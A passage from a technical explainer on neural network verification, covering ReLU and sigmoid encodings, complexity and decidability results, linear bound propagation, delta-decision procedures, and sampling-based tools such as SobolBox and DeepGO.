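Verifiers built on linear bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, have replaced ReluVal and Charon because these newer verifiers keep a sloped linear bound at an unstable neuron, where ReluVal usually keeps only a constant.

### Why neurons should not become variables

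ReLU has an exact polynomial description, so one could also encode the whole network for a polynomial solver, with a variable for each neuron. This encoding suits interval solvers poorly because it turns a question about inequalities into one about equations.

In the running example the variables are x, u and v, and the network's behaviour is a curve in three-dimensional space. No box lies entirely on the curve, and a random test point has probability zero of landing on it. raSAT handles equations with the intermediate value theorem, but that doesn't help here because it needs the left side of the equation to change sign on a box where the inequalities hold. For a ReLU, the inequalities are u ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0, and the equation is u(u − x) = 0. Wherever both inequalities hold, the product is at least 0, so it never changes sign.

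Loosening the equation to u(u − x) ≤ δ makes it solvable but allows errors larger than δ. At x = 0, u can be as large as √δ, so δ = 0.001 allows an error of about 0.03 in one neuron, which later layers can amplify.

Isac and colleagues instead define ReLU by cases: the output equals the input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. In each case the equation is linear and changes sign, so the intermediate value theorem applies again. This requires one case distinction per neuron and a search over all the extra variables. For an ACAS Xu network, halving every range once creates 32 boxes if the search covers only the five inputs, and 2^305 boxes if it covers all the variables in the polynomial description.

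ReluVal and Charon use forward evaluation, which computes the network's output from its input. Only the inputs are variables, so every test point automatically satisfies the network's equations, leaving a single inequality to check, such as f(x) > L. A solver that also treats neurons as variables can get part of this benefit by splitting only the inputs and deriving the neurons' ranges from them, which amounts to forward evaluation.

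### Networks that are polynomials

The raSAT theorem applies unchanged to networks whose activations are all polynomials, the class that Alexandr and colleagues study.

The loop can run on such a network by forward evaluation or by expanding the formula first, and neither always gives tighter bounds. Consider two neurons that compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs in [0, 1], and an output that subtracts the second from the first. Forward evaluation gives [0, 4] − [0, 1] = [−1, 4]. Expanding the formula first gives 4x₁x₂, whose interval bounds are [0, 4], the exact range. In the earlier example (x − 1)², however, expansion made the bounds worse.

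Expanding a network into a single polynomial is rarely practical. With five inputs, the polynomial for six layers of square activations can have more than 11 million terms. Two such layers on a 784-pixel image can produce about 16 billion terms. Forward evaluation takes only about as many operations as running the network a few times.

Polynomials have an advantage when the loop fails, because exact solvers can take over. Fatnassi and Shoukry (2021) built a solver on this idea in *PolyAR*. It bounds each polynomial above and below by polynomials of degree at most two, and uses these bounds to find regions where the original polynomial is certainly positive or certainly negative. It repeats this until the undecided regions are small, then passes them to the exact solvers Z3 and Yices in parallel.

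### How hard the problems are in the worst case

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every question about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, including touching cases, as Isac and colleagues recall. The standard method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time up to (md)^(2ⁿ) for m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, according to Fatnassi and Shoukry. The running example with the limit 1 has only two neurons, but it has nine polynomial conditions of degree at most 2 in three variables, so the bound is 18⁸, or about 11 billion. Actual running times are far below this bound, but in 2013 To and Ogawa put the practical limit at around eight variables and degree 10.

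ReLU verification is NP-complete, so it is easier in theory than this method suggests. If the on/off state of every neuron at a counterexample is known, a linear program can quickly confirm that such a counterexample exists. The difficulty is finding those states.

A small construction shows why no fast general method is likely. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies m clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. Give a network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable, and write a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. For a clause with the terms a, b and c, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if all three terms are 0, and it is 0 if at least one of them is 1. Another neuron per variable gives pᵢ = xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is

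g = m − (sum of the clause neurons) − m × (sum of the pᵢ).

When every input is 0 or 1, g counts the satisfied clauses. Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers g, because it reduces the penalty by at least as much as it can reduce the clause terms. The maximum of g is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. The property "g is at most m − 1/2" is true exactly when the formula has no solution, and it then holds with a margin of at least 1/2. So the hardness doesn't come from tiny margins. Isac and colleagues report that finding a network's extreme outputs remains NP-complete even when a fixed error is allowed. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the hardness doesn't depend on carefully chosen weights either.

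Without activations, a network is an affine map, and linear programming verifies it in polynomial time. If the weights are known only up to a tolerance, the constraints contain products of unknown weights and neuron values, which are polynomials. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that verification is then as hard as solving general polynomial constraints, even without activations and for arbitrarily tight tolerances.

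### Does a small number of inputs make it easy?

For a network with a fixed number of inputs and layers, an exact method runs in polynomial time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a flat surface, and n such surfaces cut a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. Later layers cut these further. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all regions and solves linear programs on each. For k hidden layers of n neurons, this takes about n^(kd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. The method does not depend on the margin, so it also handles touching cases. The running example has one input and two neurons, which gives three regions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This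 is far below the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of neuron states, but the method would still be infeasible if the number of regions came anywhere near the bound.

Depth can make a network hard to verify even when it has few inputs. Two neurons can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and applying it twenty times in a row gives a function of one input with more than a million straight pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that, when depth is unlimited, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input.

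For a network of fixed depth with d inputs and size n, an algorithm that takes 2^d × n³ steps would be far better than one that takes n^d, because its running time would grow only moderately with n. Froese and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n. They turn a graph whose nodes have k colours into a ReLU network with k inputs and one hidden layer. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains a clique with one node of each colour, meaning k nodes that are all connected to each other. Otherwise the maximum is lower by at least 1. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. An algorithm whose exponent of n does not depend on d would also find these cliques with an exponent that does not depend on k, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. With more layers, the problem is hard for higher levels of the W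 hierarchy.

Froese and colleagues also derived a sharper result, that no algorithm can do substantially better than n raised to a multiple of d. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists the consequences. The results that lose their proof include the lower bound for finding cliques, on which Froese and colleagues' bound rests.

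The sharper bound may still be true without the hypothesis, but nobody now has even a conditional proof that region enumeration is close to the best possible method. The W[1]-hardness result stands, because the construction from cliques doesn't use the hypothesis. That result is meaningful because W[1]-hard problems are believed to have no algorithm of the better kind. The hypothesis would have implied this, so the belief has lost one supporting argument. NP-completeness is unaffected, and P versus NP remains open.

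The refutation also does not lead to a faster verifier. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)). The factor that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks very slowly as n grows. At a million variables, with base-2 logarithms and a leading constant of 1, it is still 0.97. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would probably create too many variables as well. Even for logic problems, Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method in practical SAT solvers.

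## What changes with sigmoid, tanh and other non-polynomial activations?

The raSAT loop has the same guarantees for sigmoid and tanh networks as for ReLU networks, because these networks are continuous and interval bounds on them tighten as boxes shrink. Its verdicts are correct, and it eventually decides every case except touching ones. Sigmoid also widens ranges less than ReLU because its slope never exceeds 1/4.

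A computer can't evaluate networks with these activations exactly at a test point, and no known algorithm settles every touching case. Splitting on neurons also no longer breaks a network into finitely many linear pieces.

The sigmoid counterpart of the running example is

g(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

For x in [0, 2], intervals put σ(x) in [0.5, 0.881] and σ(x − 1) in [0.269, 0.731], so g(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) lies in [−0.231, 0.612]. The true range is about [0.150, 0.245], with the maximum at x = 1/2, where g = σ(1/2) − σ(−1/2) = tanh(1/4) ≈ 0.2449. With plain intervals, the box-splitting loop proves that g is at most 0.3 after eight splits and 17 evaluations, ending with nine boxes.

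### Test points without exact values

The exact tests that work for ReLU networks fail for sigmoid networks at almost every input. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that eˣ is transcendental (not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients) for every rational x except 0. So σ(x) is irrational for these x, and a program can only compute a narrow range that contains it.

That is enough when the output differs from the limit. To refute "g is at most 0.2449", we evaluate g(1/2) to five decimals and get 0.24492, which is larger. If the limit is closer to the output, we need more digits, but some number of digits always suffices.

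If the output equals the limit exactly, more digits never help. Add a neuron to the example that ignores the input and always outputs σ(1/2). Since tanh(1/4) = 2σ(1/2) − 1, the function

h(x) = g(x) − 2σ(1/2) + 1

has a maximum of exactly 0, at x = 1/2. The query h(x) ≥ 0 therefore has one solution, and halving [0, 2] twice gives a box with that point as an edge. But a loop that tests it gets a range such as [−0.000001, 0.000001] and then ever smaller ranges around 0. None of them shows whether h(1/2) is 0 or slightly negative.

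In this case, algebra shows that h(1/2) is exactly 0. With t = e^(1/2), σ(1/2) is t/(t + 1) and σ(−1/2) is 1/(t + 1), and substituting these into h(1/2) makes everything cancel. The same method works at any rational input of a network with one hidden layer and rational weights. All the exponentials are then powers of t = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator of the exponents, so the output minus the limit is a quotient of polynomials in t. Because t is transcendental, this quotient can be 0 only if every coefficient of its numerator is 0.

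With two hidden layers, numbers such as e^σ(1) appear. The theorem does not cover these because the exponent is transcendental. A general method would need Schanuel's conjecture, which dates from the 1960s. Under this conjecture, if k numbers are linearly independent over the rationals (none is a sum of rational multiples of the others), then among these numbers and their k exponentials there are at least k that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. This would imply, for instance, that no such equation connects e and π, which nobody has proved.

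*Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, describes an algorithm for deciding whether an expression built from exponentials and logarithms is 0. It runs two searches in parallel. One computes more and more digits of the expression, which eventually shows that it is not 0 if it isn't. The other looks for a symbolic reason why it must be 0, like the cancellation above. If the conjecture is true, one of the searches always ends. Otherwise, both might run forever on some input, but the algorithm would still never give a wrong answer.

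### One hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, algebra can also settle a property on a whole box. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, prove this with a change of variables. In the example, let s = eˣ, so that s runs from 1 to e². Then σ(x) = s/(s + 1) and σ(x − 1) = s/(s + e), and "g is at most L" becomes a condition on polynomials in s:

(e − 1)s ≤ L(s + 1)(s + e).

With several inputs and fractional weights, setting s = e^(x/d) for each input x, where d is the product of the weights' denominators, makes all the exponents whole numbers. Tarski's algorithm for polynomials then applies.

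The theorem applies only when the exponential of every bias, and of every box limit divided by d, is rational. No nonzero rational bias satisfies this condition, and neither does the example, where the number e appears in the inequality.

If the weights, biases, limits and property are all rational, verification with one hidden layer of sigmoids is decidable even in touching cases, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The constants in the polynomial problem are then powers of a single number t = e^(1/D). Tarski's method can leave t as an unknown and reduce the question to the signs of certain polynomials in t. Since t is transcendental, each of these is 0 only if all its coefficients are 0, and computing t to enough digits gives the signs of the rest. This method works only for one layer, because in a second layer the exponents contain fractions such as s/(s + 1) and the exponentials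 no longer turn into powers of s.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's algorithm for polynomials handles statements with "for all" as well as "there exists". In the 1950s Tarski asked whether such an algorithm also exists for statements that may contain eˣ. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but the question is still open without that assumption.

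Network verification reduces to this problem. For each neuron y = σ(z), one writes the equation

(e^z + 1) y = e^z,

and tanh has a similar equation. The question whether a counterexample exists then becomes a statement that Tarski's hoped-for algorithm could decide. Ivanov and colleagues used this reduction to show that sigmoid networks of any depth are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

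Isac and colleagues proved the converse for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm that always verifies such networks correctly would solve Tarski's problem. The proof translates statements about exponentials into verification queries.

A verification query uses only "there exists", while Tarski's statements about eˣ can also use "for all". Every such statement has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but nobody knows how to compute it in general. Isac and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing eˣ with exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that the equivalents can be computed for this function, and that being able to decide statements about it would be enough to decide statements about eˣ.

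The second obstacle is that a network can only multiply by fixed weights, while the statements multiply variables. Logarithms turn products into sums, so it is enough to build a logarithm out of activations. A query may require that a neuron's output equals x, which forces its input to be the inverse of the activation at x. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 1/2 this gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. The product of two positive variables a and b is then the c for which ln c = ln a + ln b. A few case distinctions cover zero and negative values.

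This proof depends on NLReLU, which is rarely used in practice. Isac and colleagues would like a proof without it but don't have one. So verification may still be decidable for networks that use only sigmoid and tanh, even if the answer to Tarski's question is no.

Macintyre and Wilkie also found a weaker condition that is equivalent to decidability. It concerns numbers defined as isolated solutions of equations with polynomials and exponentials. For any further expression of this kind, one must be able to compute a whole number η such that the expression's value at the solution is either exactly 0 or more than 1/η away from 0. Karimov and colleagues point out that a suitable η always exists, but whether an algorithm can find it is an open question. With such an algorithm, a verifier would know when to stop computing digits and conclude that the value is exactly 0.

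Both questions were still open in late 2026. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem, but the proof still assumes Schanuel's conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) lists the exponential case as a conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) treats Schanuel's conjecture as unproved except in a weak version.

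### Sine and GELU

According to Isac and colleagues, adding sine is known to make the theory undecidable when statements may also use eˣ and the constants π and ln 2. Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, such statements can express equations over the whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general. This argument needs unbounded variables. On a bounded box, sin(πx) = 0 has only finitely many solutions, so the result doesn't show that verifying a sine network on a box is undecidable.

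GELU, a common activation in language models, is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. That probability is an integral of e^(−t²/2), which can't be written as a finite formula of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Isac and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover GELU, and Schanuel's conjecture isn't known to imply that verifying GELU networks is decidable. The reduction to Tarski's problem does cover the similar activation x·σ(x), called SiLU or Swish.

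The raSAT loop still works for GELU because GELU's slope is bounded. GELU falls slightly before it rises, with a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, so interval arithmetic needs a special rule for it, as it does for x².

### Tangents and chords

In linear bound propagation, the two lines that bound a sigmoid depend on how the curve bends. Li and colleagues explain the rule for choosing them using sine, which also changes the direction of its bend at 0.

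Sigmoid is concave (it bends downwards) for positive inputs, so a tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the two ends of the input range lies below it. For negative inputs, the curve bends upwards, so the tangent lies below it and the chord above. When the range includes both signs, the chord usually crosses the curve. The verifier then uses a line that touches one part of the curve and stays on the correct side of the other part.

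In the example, σ(x) has inputs in [0, 2], where the curve is concave. Its tangent at the midpoint, x = 1, gives σ(x) ≤ 0.534 + 0.197x. The second neuron has inputs z = x − 1 in [−1, 1]. Its tangent at z = −1/2 stays below the curve on the whole range, which gives σ(x − 1) ≥ 0.260 + 0.235x. Subtracting, we get

g(x) ≤ 0.274 − 0.038x,

so g is at most 0.274. This proves "g is at most 0.3" without a split.

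Every tangent on the concave side is a valid upper line, so the point of contact is a free parameter, like the slope α for ReLU, that a verifier can improve with gradient steps. Moving the contact point of the first line from 1 to 1/2 gives it the same slope as the second line. The terms with x then cancel, and the upper bound is exactly tanh(1/4), the true maximum. The verifier can make the lower bound exact in the same way.

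| Bounds on g over [0, 2] | Computed range |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−0.231, 0.612] |
| Lines with the contact points above, and their mirror images | [0.141, 0.274] |
| Lines with the best contact points | [0.150, 0.245] |

The result is exact because both upper-limit lines touch their curves at the same input, x = 1/2. In a larger network, the lines for different neurons generally touch at different inputs, which leaves some slack.

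### Where to split a curved neuron

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid still has slack after a split, because both pieces are curved. A verifier can keep splitting the same neuron, so no finite set of cases guarantees that the search will end.

The verifier also has to choose a split point, and 0 is not always a good one. Suppose a sigmoid neuron's input lies in [−1, 5]. After a split at 0, the lower line on [0, 5] is a chord that falls up to 0.18 below the curve, while the gap on [−1, 0] is almost zero. After a split at 2, the largest gap is about 0.055 on [−1, 2] and 0.035 on [2, 5].

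The α,β-CROWN verifier handles such splits with a component called GenBaB. According to Li and colleagues, GenBaB divides the input ranges of nonlinear operations and optimises multipliers for the split conditions, as β-CROWN does for ReLU. Ladner and colleagues list it among the techniques in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Li and colleagues say that β-CROWN and GenBaB can achieve complete verification without splitting the input box. For curved activations, however, the slack vanishes only as the pieces become arbitrarily small, so such a method is guaranteed to reach an answer only for properties with a positive margin.

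### What smoothness gives back

ReLU has a kink, and sigmoid doesn't. A verifier can use this to get bounds that tighten much faster. By the mean value theorem, for any x in a box with centre c,

g(x) = g(c) + g′(ξ)(x − c)

for some point ξ between c and x. Interval arithmetic bounds the slope g′ over the whole box. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so this takes little extra work. On [0, 1], the two slopes both lie in [0.197, 0.25], so g′ lies in [−0.053, 0.053]. With c = 1/2, g is at most 0.2449 + 0.053 × 0.5 ≈ 0.272, against 0.462 from plain intervals.

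As the box shrinks, the computed range of the slope narrows in proportion, and it is multiplied by a distance that also shrinks. The excess over the true maximum therefore falls with the square of the width:

| Box | Excess, plain intervals | Excess, mean-value bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.217 | 0.0267 |
| [1/4, 3/4] | 0.113 | 0.0071 |
| [3/8, 5/8] | 0.058 | 0.0018 |

Halving the box halves the first excess and divides the second by about four. With mean-value bounds, the loop proves that g is at most 0.3 with one split and three evaluations, instead of eight splits and 17 evaluations.

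If the excess is at most D × w² for a box of width w, a margin m allows boxes of width √(m/D). Halving the margin then multiplies the box count by at most √2 for each input, instead of the 2 in the worst-case estimate for the loop. With five inputs, that is a factor of at most 5.7 instead of 32.

The improvement matters most near a smooth maximum, where the function is nearly flat. With plain intervals and a tiny margin, all boxes of width w within a distance of about √w from the peak stay undecided, and their number grows as w shrinks. With the quadratic excess, only boxes within a distance of about w stay undecided, so their number remains roughly constant. Some always remain if the maximum exactly equals the bound being verified, because the excess is positive on every box that contains the peak. The method also doesn't help at a ReLU kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1 however small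 the box is.

The error of a tangent or a chord shrinks with the square of the range's width. On a range of width w, a chord is at most about 0.012 × w² from the sigmoid curve.

Ivanov and colleagues use smoothness in another way, which brings back polynomials. For a fixed input x, let y(t) = σ(tx). Then y starts at 1/2, ends at σ(x) when t = 1, and follows the differential equation

dy/dt = x·y·(1 − y),

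whose right side is a polynomial. Verisig, their tool, replaces each layer of a network with such equations and hands the result to Flow*, a program that bounds the solutions of differential equations. This suits networks that control a physical system, because the system's own motion is also given by differential equations. They proved that a network drives an underpowered car up a hill in a standard test problem, and that another flies a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles.

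The alternative was to approximate each sigmoid with straight-line pieces and use an optimiser that handles yes/no variables. This was faster than Verisig with Flow* on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### What a delta-sat answer does not show

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed giving up on exact ties and asking a slightly different question. A delta-decision procedure takes a small number δ > 0 and returns one of two verdicts:

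- **unsat**: the original constraints have no solution, so the property is proved;
- **delta-sat**: the constraints have a solution after each is loosened by δ. For example, f(x) > 0 becomes f(x) > −δ, and f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ.

If the original constraints have no solution but the loosened ones do, the procedure may return either verdict. It never has to decide whether two values are exactly equal, so it always terminates on a bounded box. It works for any function that a computer can evaluate to any desired accuracy. Ivanov and colleagues note that sigmoid is such a function, so verification of sigmoid networks is delta-decidable at any depth. dReal, the interval solver in the comparison with raSAT, works this way.

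Suppose we ask whether g can exceed 0.245, with δ = 0.001. It can't, because its maximum is 0.24492. But the loosened constraint g > 0.244 has solutions, so the solver may return delta-sat with x = 1/2. Evaluating g(1/2) shows that this point is not a counterexample, but the evaluation doesn't prove the property. With δ = 0.00001, the loosened constraint g > 0.24499 has no solution, so the solver must return unsat. In a touching case, where the maximum equals the threshold, every δ allows delta-sat.

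The effect of δ also depends on how one writes the problem. If the two neurons are separate variables, u = σ(x) and v = σ(x − 1), the solver may loosen both equations as well as the final inequality. These errors can total 3δ, so any limit below about 0.248 can produce a false alarm.

Allowing an error only in the output is easier to interpret. Isac and colleagues show that this doesn't restrict which properties one can check, because a few extra neurons can turn any combination of linear output conditions into a single condition. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is 0 if a and b are both at least 0, and negative otherwise. To express that a is strictly negative, they add an input ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1 and require −ε − a ≥ 0. With a fixed error tolerance, checking a property is no harder than NP-complete for sigmoid networks either, so their extra difficulty comes from requiring exact answers.

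Some properties of control systems contain a touching case by design. To prove that a system settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls with every step. The system stands still at the target, so V cannot fall there and the condition holds with equality. In one example by Li and colleagues, the verifier proves that after each step V is less than 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.000001. This shows that V falls to about 0.00001 as long as the system stays in the verified box, but not that the system reaches the target.

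For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target. They then prove that the system enters this region in finite time and stays there.

### Interval solvers on tanh networks

Barrier functions are a common test for such solvers. A control barrier function B assigns a number to every state of a system. B must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B ≥ 0, some allowed control action must keep B from falling too fast. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 can then stay safe. If B is a neural network, verifying these conditions requires bounding the product of the network's gradient and the system's equations of motion, as well as the network's output.

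Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this with linear bounds throughout. They bound the equations of motion by a straight-line approximation around a point, plus a guaranteed limit on its error. For a product ab with a ≥ l and b ≥ m, they use the fact that (a − l)(b − m) is at least 0, which gives the linear lower bound

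ab ≥ ma + lb − lm.

If the bounds are inconclusive, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. The regions are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of boxes, because the condition couples several inputs.

Vertovec and colleagues compared this method with dReal on identical tanh networks. Each row is a different control problem.

| Neurons per layer | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
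|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from the linear method processing many regions at once on a graphics processor, so the times don't show how much the tighter bounds contribute. A small network can also be hard to verify. The network in the last row has fewer neurons than the one in the fourth row, but the method examined over 300 times as many regions. Vertovec and colleagues found that most of the splitting happens where the margin is small, meaning that B or the condition on its slope is close to 0.

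dReal remains useful for small formulas. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), dReal checks a quadratic Lyapunov function, and α,β-CROWN checks the neural one. Li and colleagues have since added an interface that accepts existing dReal scripts, so that users can run them on α,β-CROWN by changing one line.

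## What can point samples prove on their own?

The raSAT loop uses point samples only to search for counterexamples, but they can also prove a property given a limit on how fast the output changes. Without that limit, random points still give a weaker guarantee about the share of inputs that violate the property, but not about whether any input does.

### Random points, Sobol points and gradient attacks

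Random points leave uneven gaps. Among 1,024 random points in an interval, the largest gap is typically seven or eight times the average. A Sobol sequence puts each new point into a gap left by earlier points. On the interval from 0 to 1 it starts with 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, and its first 1,024 points are the multiples of 1/1,024. These points hit every interval of violating inputs longer than 1/1,024, while 1,024 random points miss a given interval of length 1/1,024 about 37% of the time.

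Better placement has a limited benefit. Cutting a box across one input at each of n points gives at most n + 1 slabs with no point inside, and the largest slab fills at least 1/(n + 1) of the box. So for any 1,024 points, however they are chosen, some region with at least 1/1,025 of the volume contains none of them.

A gradient attack also uses the slope of the output. Projected gradient descent starts at some point, computes how the margin changes with each input, moves every input a small step in the direction that reduces the margin, and moves any input that has left the box back to its edge. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all inputs, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. In the running example, an attack on "f is at most 0.9" that starts at x = 0.3 computes a slope of 1 and moves right until f exceeds 0.9. But if the network also has a narrow spike between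 1 and 2, the slope around the spike is 0, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in.

Gradient attacks find most of the known counterexamples in current benchmarks. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 in the regular track of the 2026 competition, while the winner found 1,182. Gradient attacks do worse where the violating regions are small, as in the ReluVal tests on ACAS Xu.

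### SobolBox

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box that it can only evaluate. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, it works in five steps:

1. The solver Z3 extracts the input limits from the query.
2. The tool evaluates the network at Sobol points in the box. If one of them violates the property, the answer is sat.
3. Otherwise it takes the points with the most extreme outputs and improves them by optimisation. It uses a particle swarm, in which many candidate points move around the box and share their best finds, and L-BFGS-B, a local method that stays inside the box.
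4. It checks the improved points for violations and searches around them with Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decisions and no gradients.
5. Z3 receives the smallest and largest value found for each output. If no outputs within these ranges can violate the property, the answer is unsat. Otherwise it is unknown.

The competition report calls the unsat verdict in step 5 "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may miss the true maximum. If it does, the real range is wider than the one Z3 checks, and a violation may lie in the unchecked part. The tool's separate mode for yes/no inputs never returns unsat.

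In the competition's regular track, SobolBox got 355 sat and 204 unsat verdicts right, and the organisers counted two more results as wrong or without a valid counterexample. So the search usually found the true extremes on the problems it attempted. The record is weaker evidence about hard problems, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and a false unsat is detected only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

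*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes an earlier tool of the same kind and gives its full algorithm. The tool uses Latin hypercube samples, which cover the range of each input evenly. It takes 20 times as many samples as there are inputs, so 100 for ACAS Xu, which has five. In one test of ten properties on each of five ACAS Xu networks, the tool returned "holds" 20 times, "violated" 15 times and "unknown" 15 times, in 319 seconds total.

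On one ACAS Xu network, 0.15% of the input region violates a property that Katz and colleagues introduced, and a sample of 100 random points misses the violating part 86% of the time. When it does, finding a violation depends on the local optimisation.

The same design also leads to "unknown" results on true properties. Suppose one output is u and another is u + 0.1, with u between 0 and 1. The first is always smaller, but the ranges [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap, so Z3 cannot prove this. The tool returned "unknown" on two of the five networks for the rule about an intruder directly ahead, which Katz and colleagues had proved for 42 networks. Sampling the difference between the two outputs would avoid this problem.

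### Proof from a grid

Suppose that whenever no input moves by more than r, the output moves by at most K × r. K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If every point of the box lies within r of a tested point, then

maximum over the box ≤ largest tested value + K × r.

In the running example, f is the difference of two ReLUs whose slopes both lie between 0 and 1, so its slope lies between −1 and 1 and K = 1 works. Every point in [0, 2] is within r = 0.25 of one of the test points 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The largest tested value is 1, so f is at most 1 + K × r = 1.25 on the whole interval. Four evaluations prove the property, whereas the raSAT loop needed nine. No grid can prove the touching property "f is at most 1" this way, because K × r is always positive.

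Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives K = 2 for this network, which doubles the number of points. In general, a box with d inputs and sides of length s needs

(s × K / 2m)^d points

when the margin is m. With K = 1,000, which is modest for a deep network, sides of 2 and a margin of 0.25, five inputs need 4,000⁵ points, or about 10¹⁸. This is the same exponential growth as in box splitting, because each tested point stands for the small box around it.

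DeepGO, a tool that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, introduced, chooses the points one after another. Between two neighbouring tested points a and b, the function can't exceed

(f(a) + f(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2.

These limits form a sawtooth curve over the whole interval. DeepGO evaluates f at the peak of the highest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two lower ones, and stops when the highest remaining tooth is close enough to the largest value of f found so far. The published version finds the minimum in the same way. For the running example with K = 1, testing 0 and 2 gives one tooth of height 1.5 at x = 1.5. Testing that point gives f = 1 and two teeth of height 1.25, so three evaluations prove that f is at most 1.25.

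With several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches. To evaluate one value of the first input, it searches over the second, and so on. If each search uses five points, eight inputs require 390,625 network runs and 196 inputs require about 10¹³⁷. Ruan and colleagues therefore varied only 8 of the 196 pixels in their tests on handwritten digits. For one image, they found that whatever values these 8 pixels take, the network's confidence that the digit is a 0 stays between 74.36% and 99.98%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the number of changed inputs as DeepGO's main restriction.

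Network size matters much less, because DeepGO only has to run the network. On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, while Reluplex timed out on four of them.

The proof holds only if K is valid. Ruan and colleagues derive valid constants for each type of layer from its weights, but these are large and make the search slow. In practice, they propose setting K to the steepest slope seen between neighbouring tested points, times a factor above 1. They argue that this is safe because the tested points eventually become dense enough to reveal the true slope, but the search stops after finitely many points and can miss it. If the running example has a hidden spike between 1 and 2, and DeepGO searches that interval, the first two points give the same value. The estimated slope is then 0, the sawtooth is flat, and the search ends at once with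 a maximum of 1. A run with an estimated K is therefore a good search for the extremes, but it isn't a proof. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K in the same way.

### Why polynomials are easier

For a polynomial, the degree alone limits the change between points. Let p be a polynomial of degree k on [−1, 1], and let M be the largest value of |p| there. Markov's inequality limits the slope of p to k² × M. Now take a grid with spacing h, so that every point lies within h/2 of a grid point. Next to the place where |p| = M, there is a grid point where |p| is at least M − (h/2) × k² × M. Solving for M gives

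M ≤ (largest |p| on the grid) / (1 − hk²/2), for h below 2/k².

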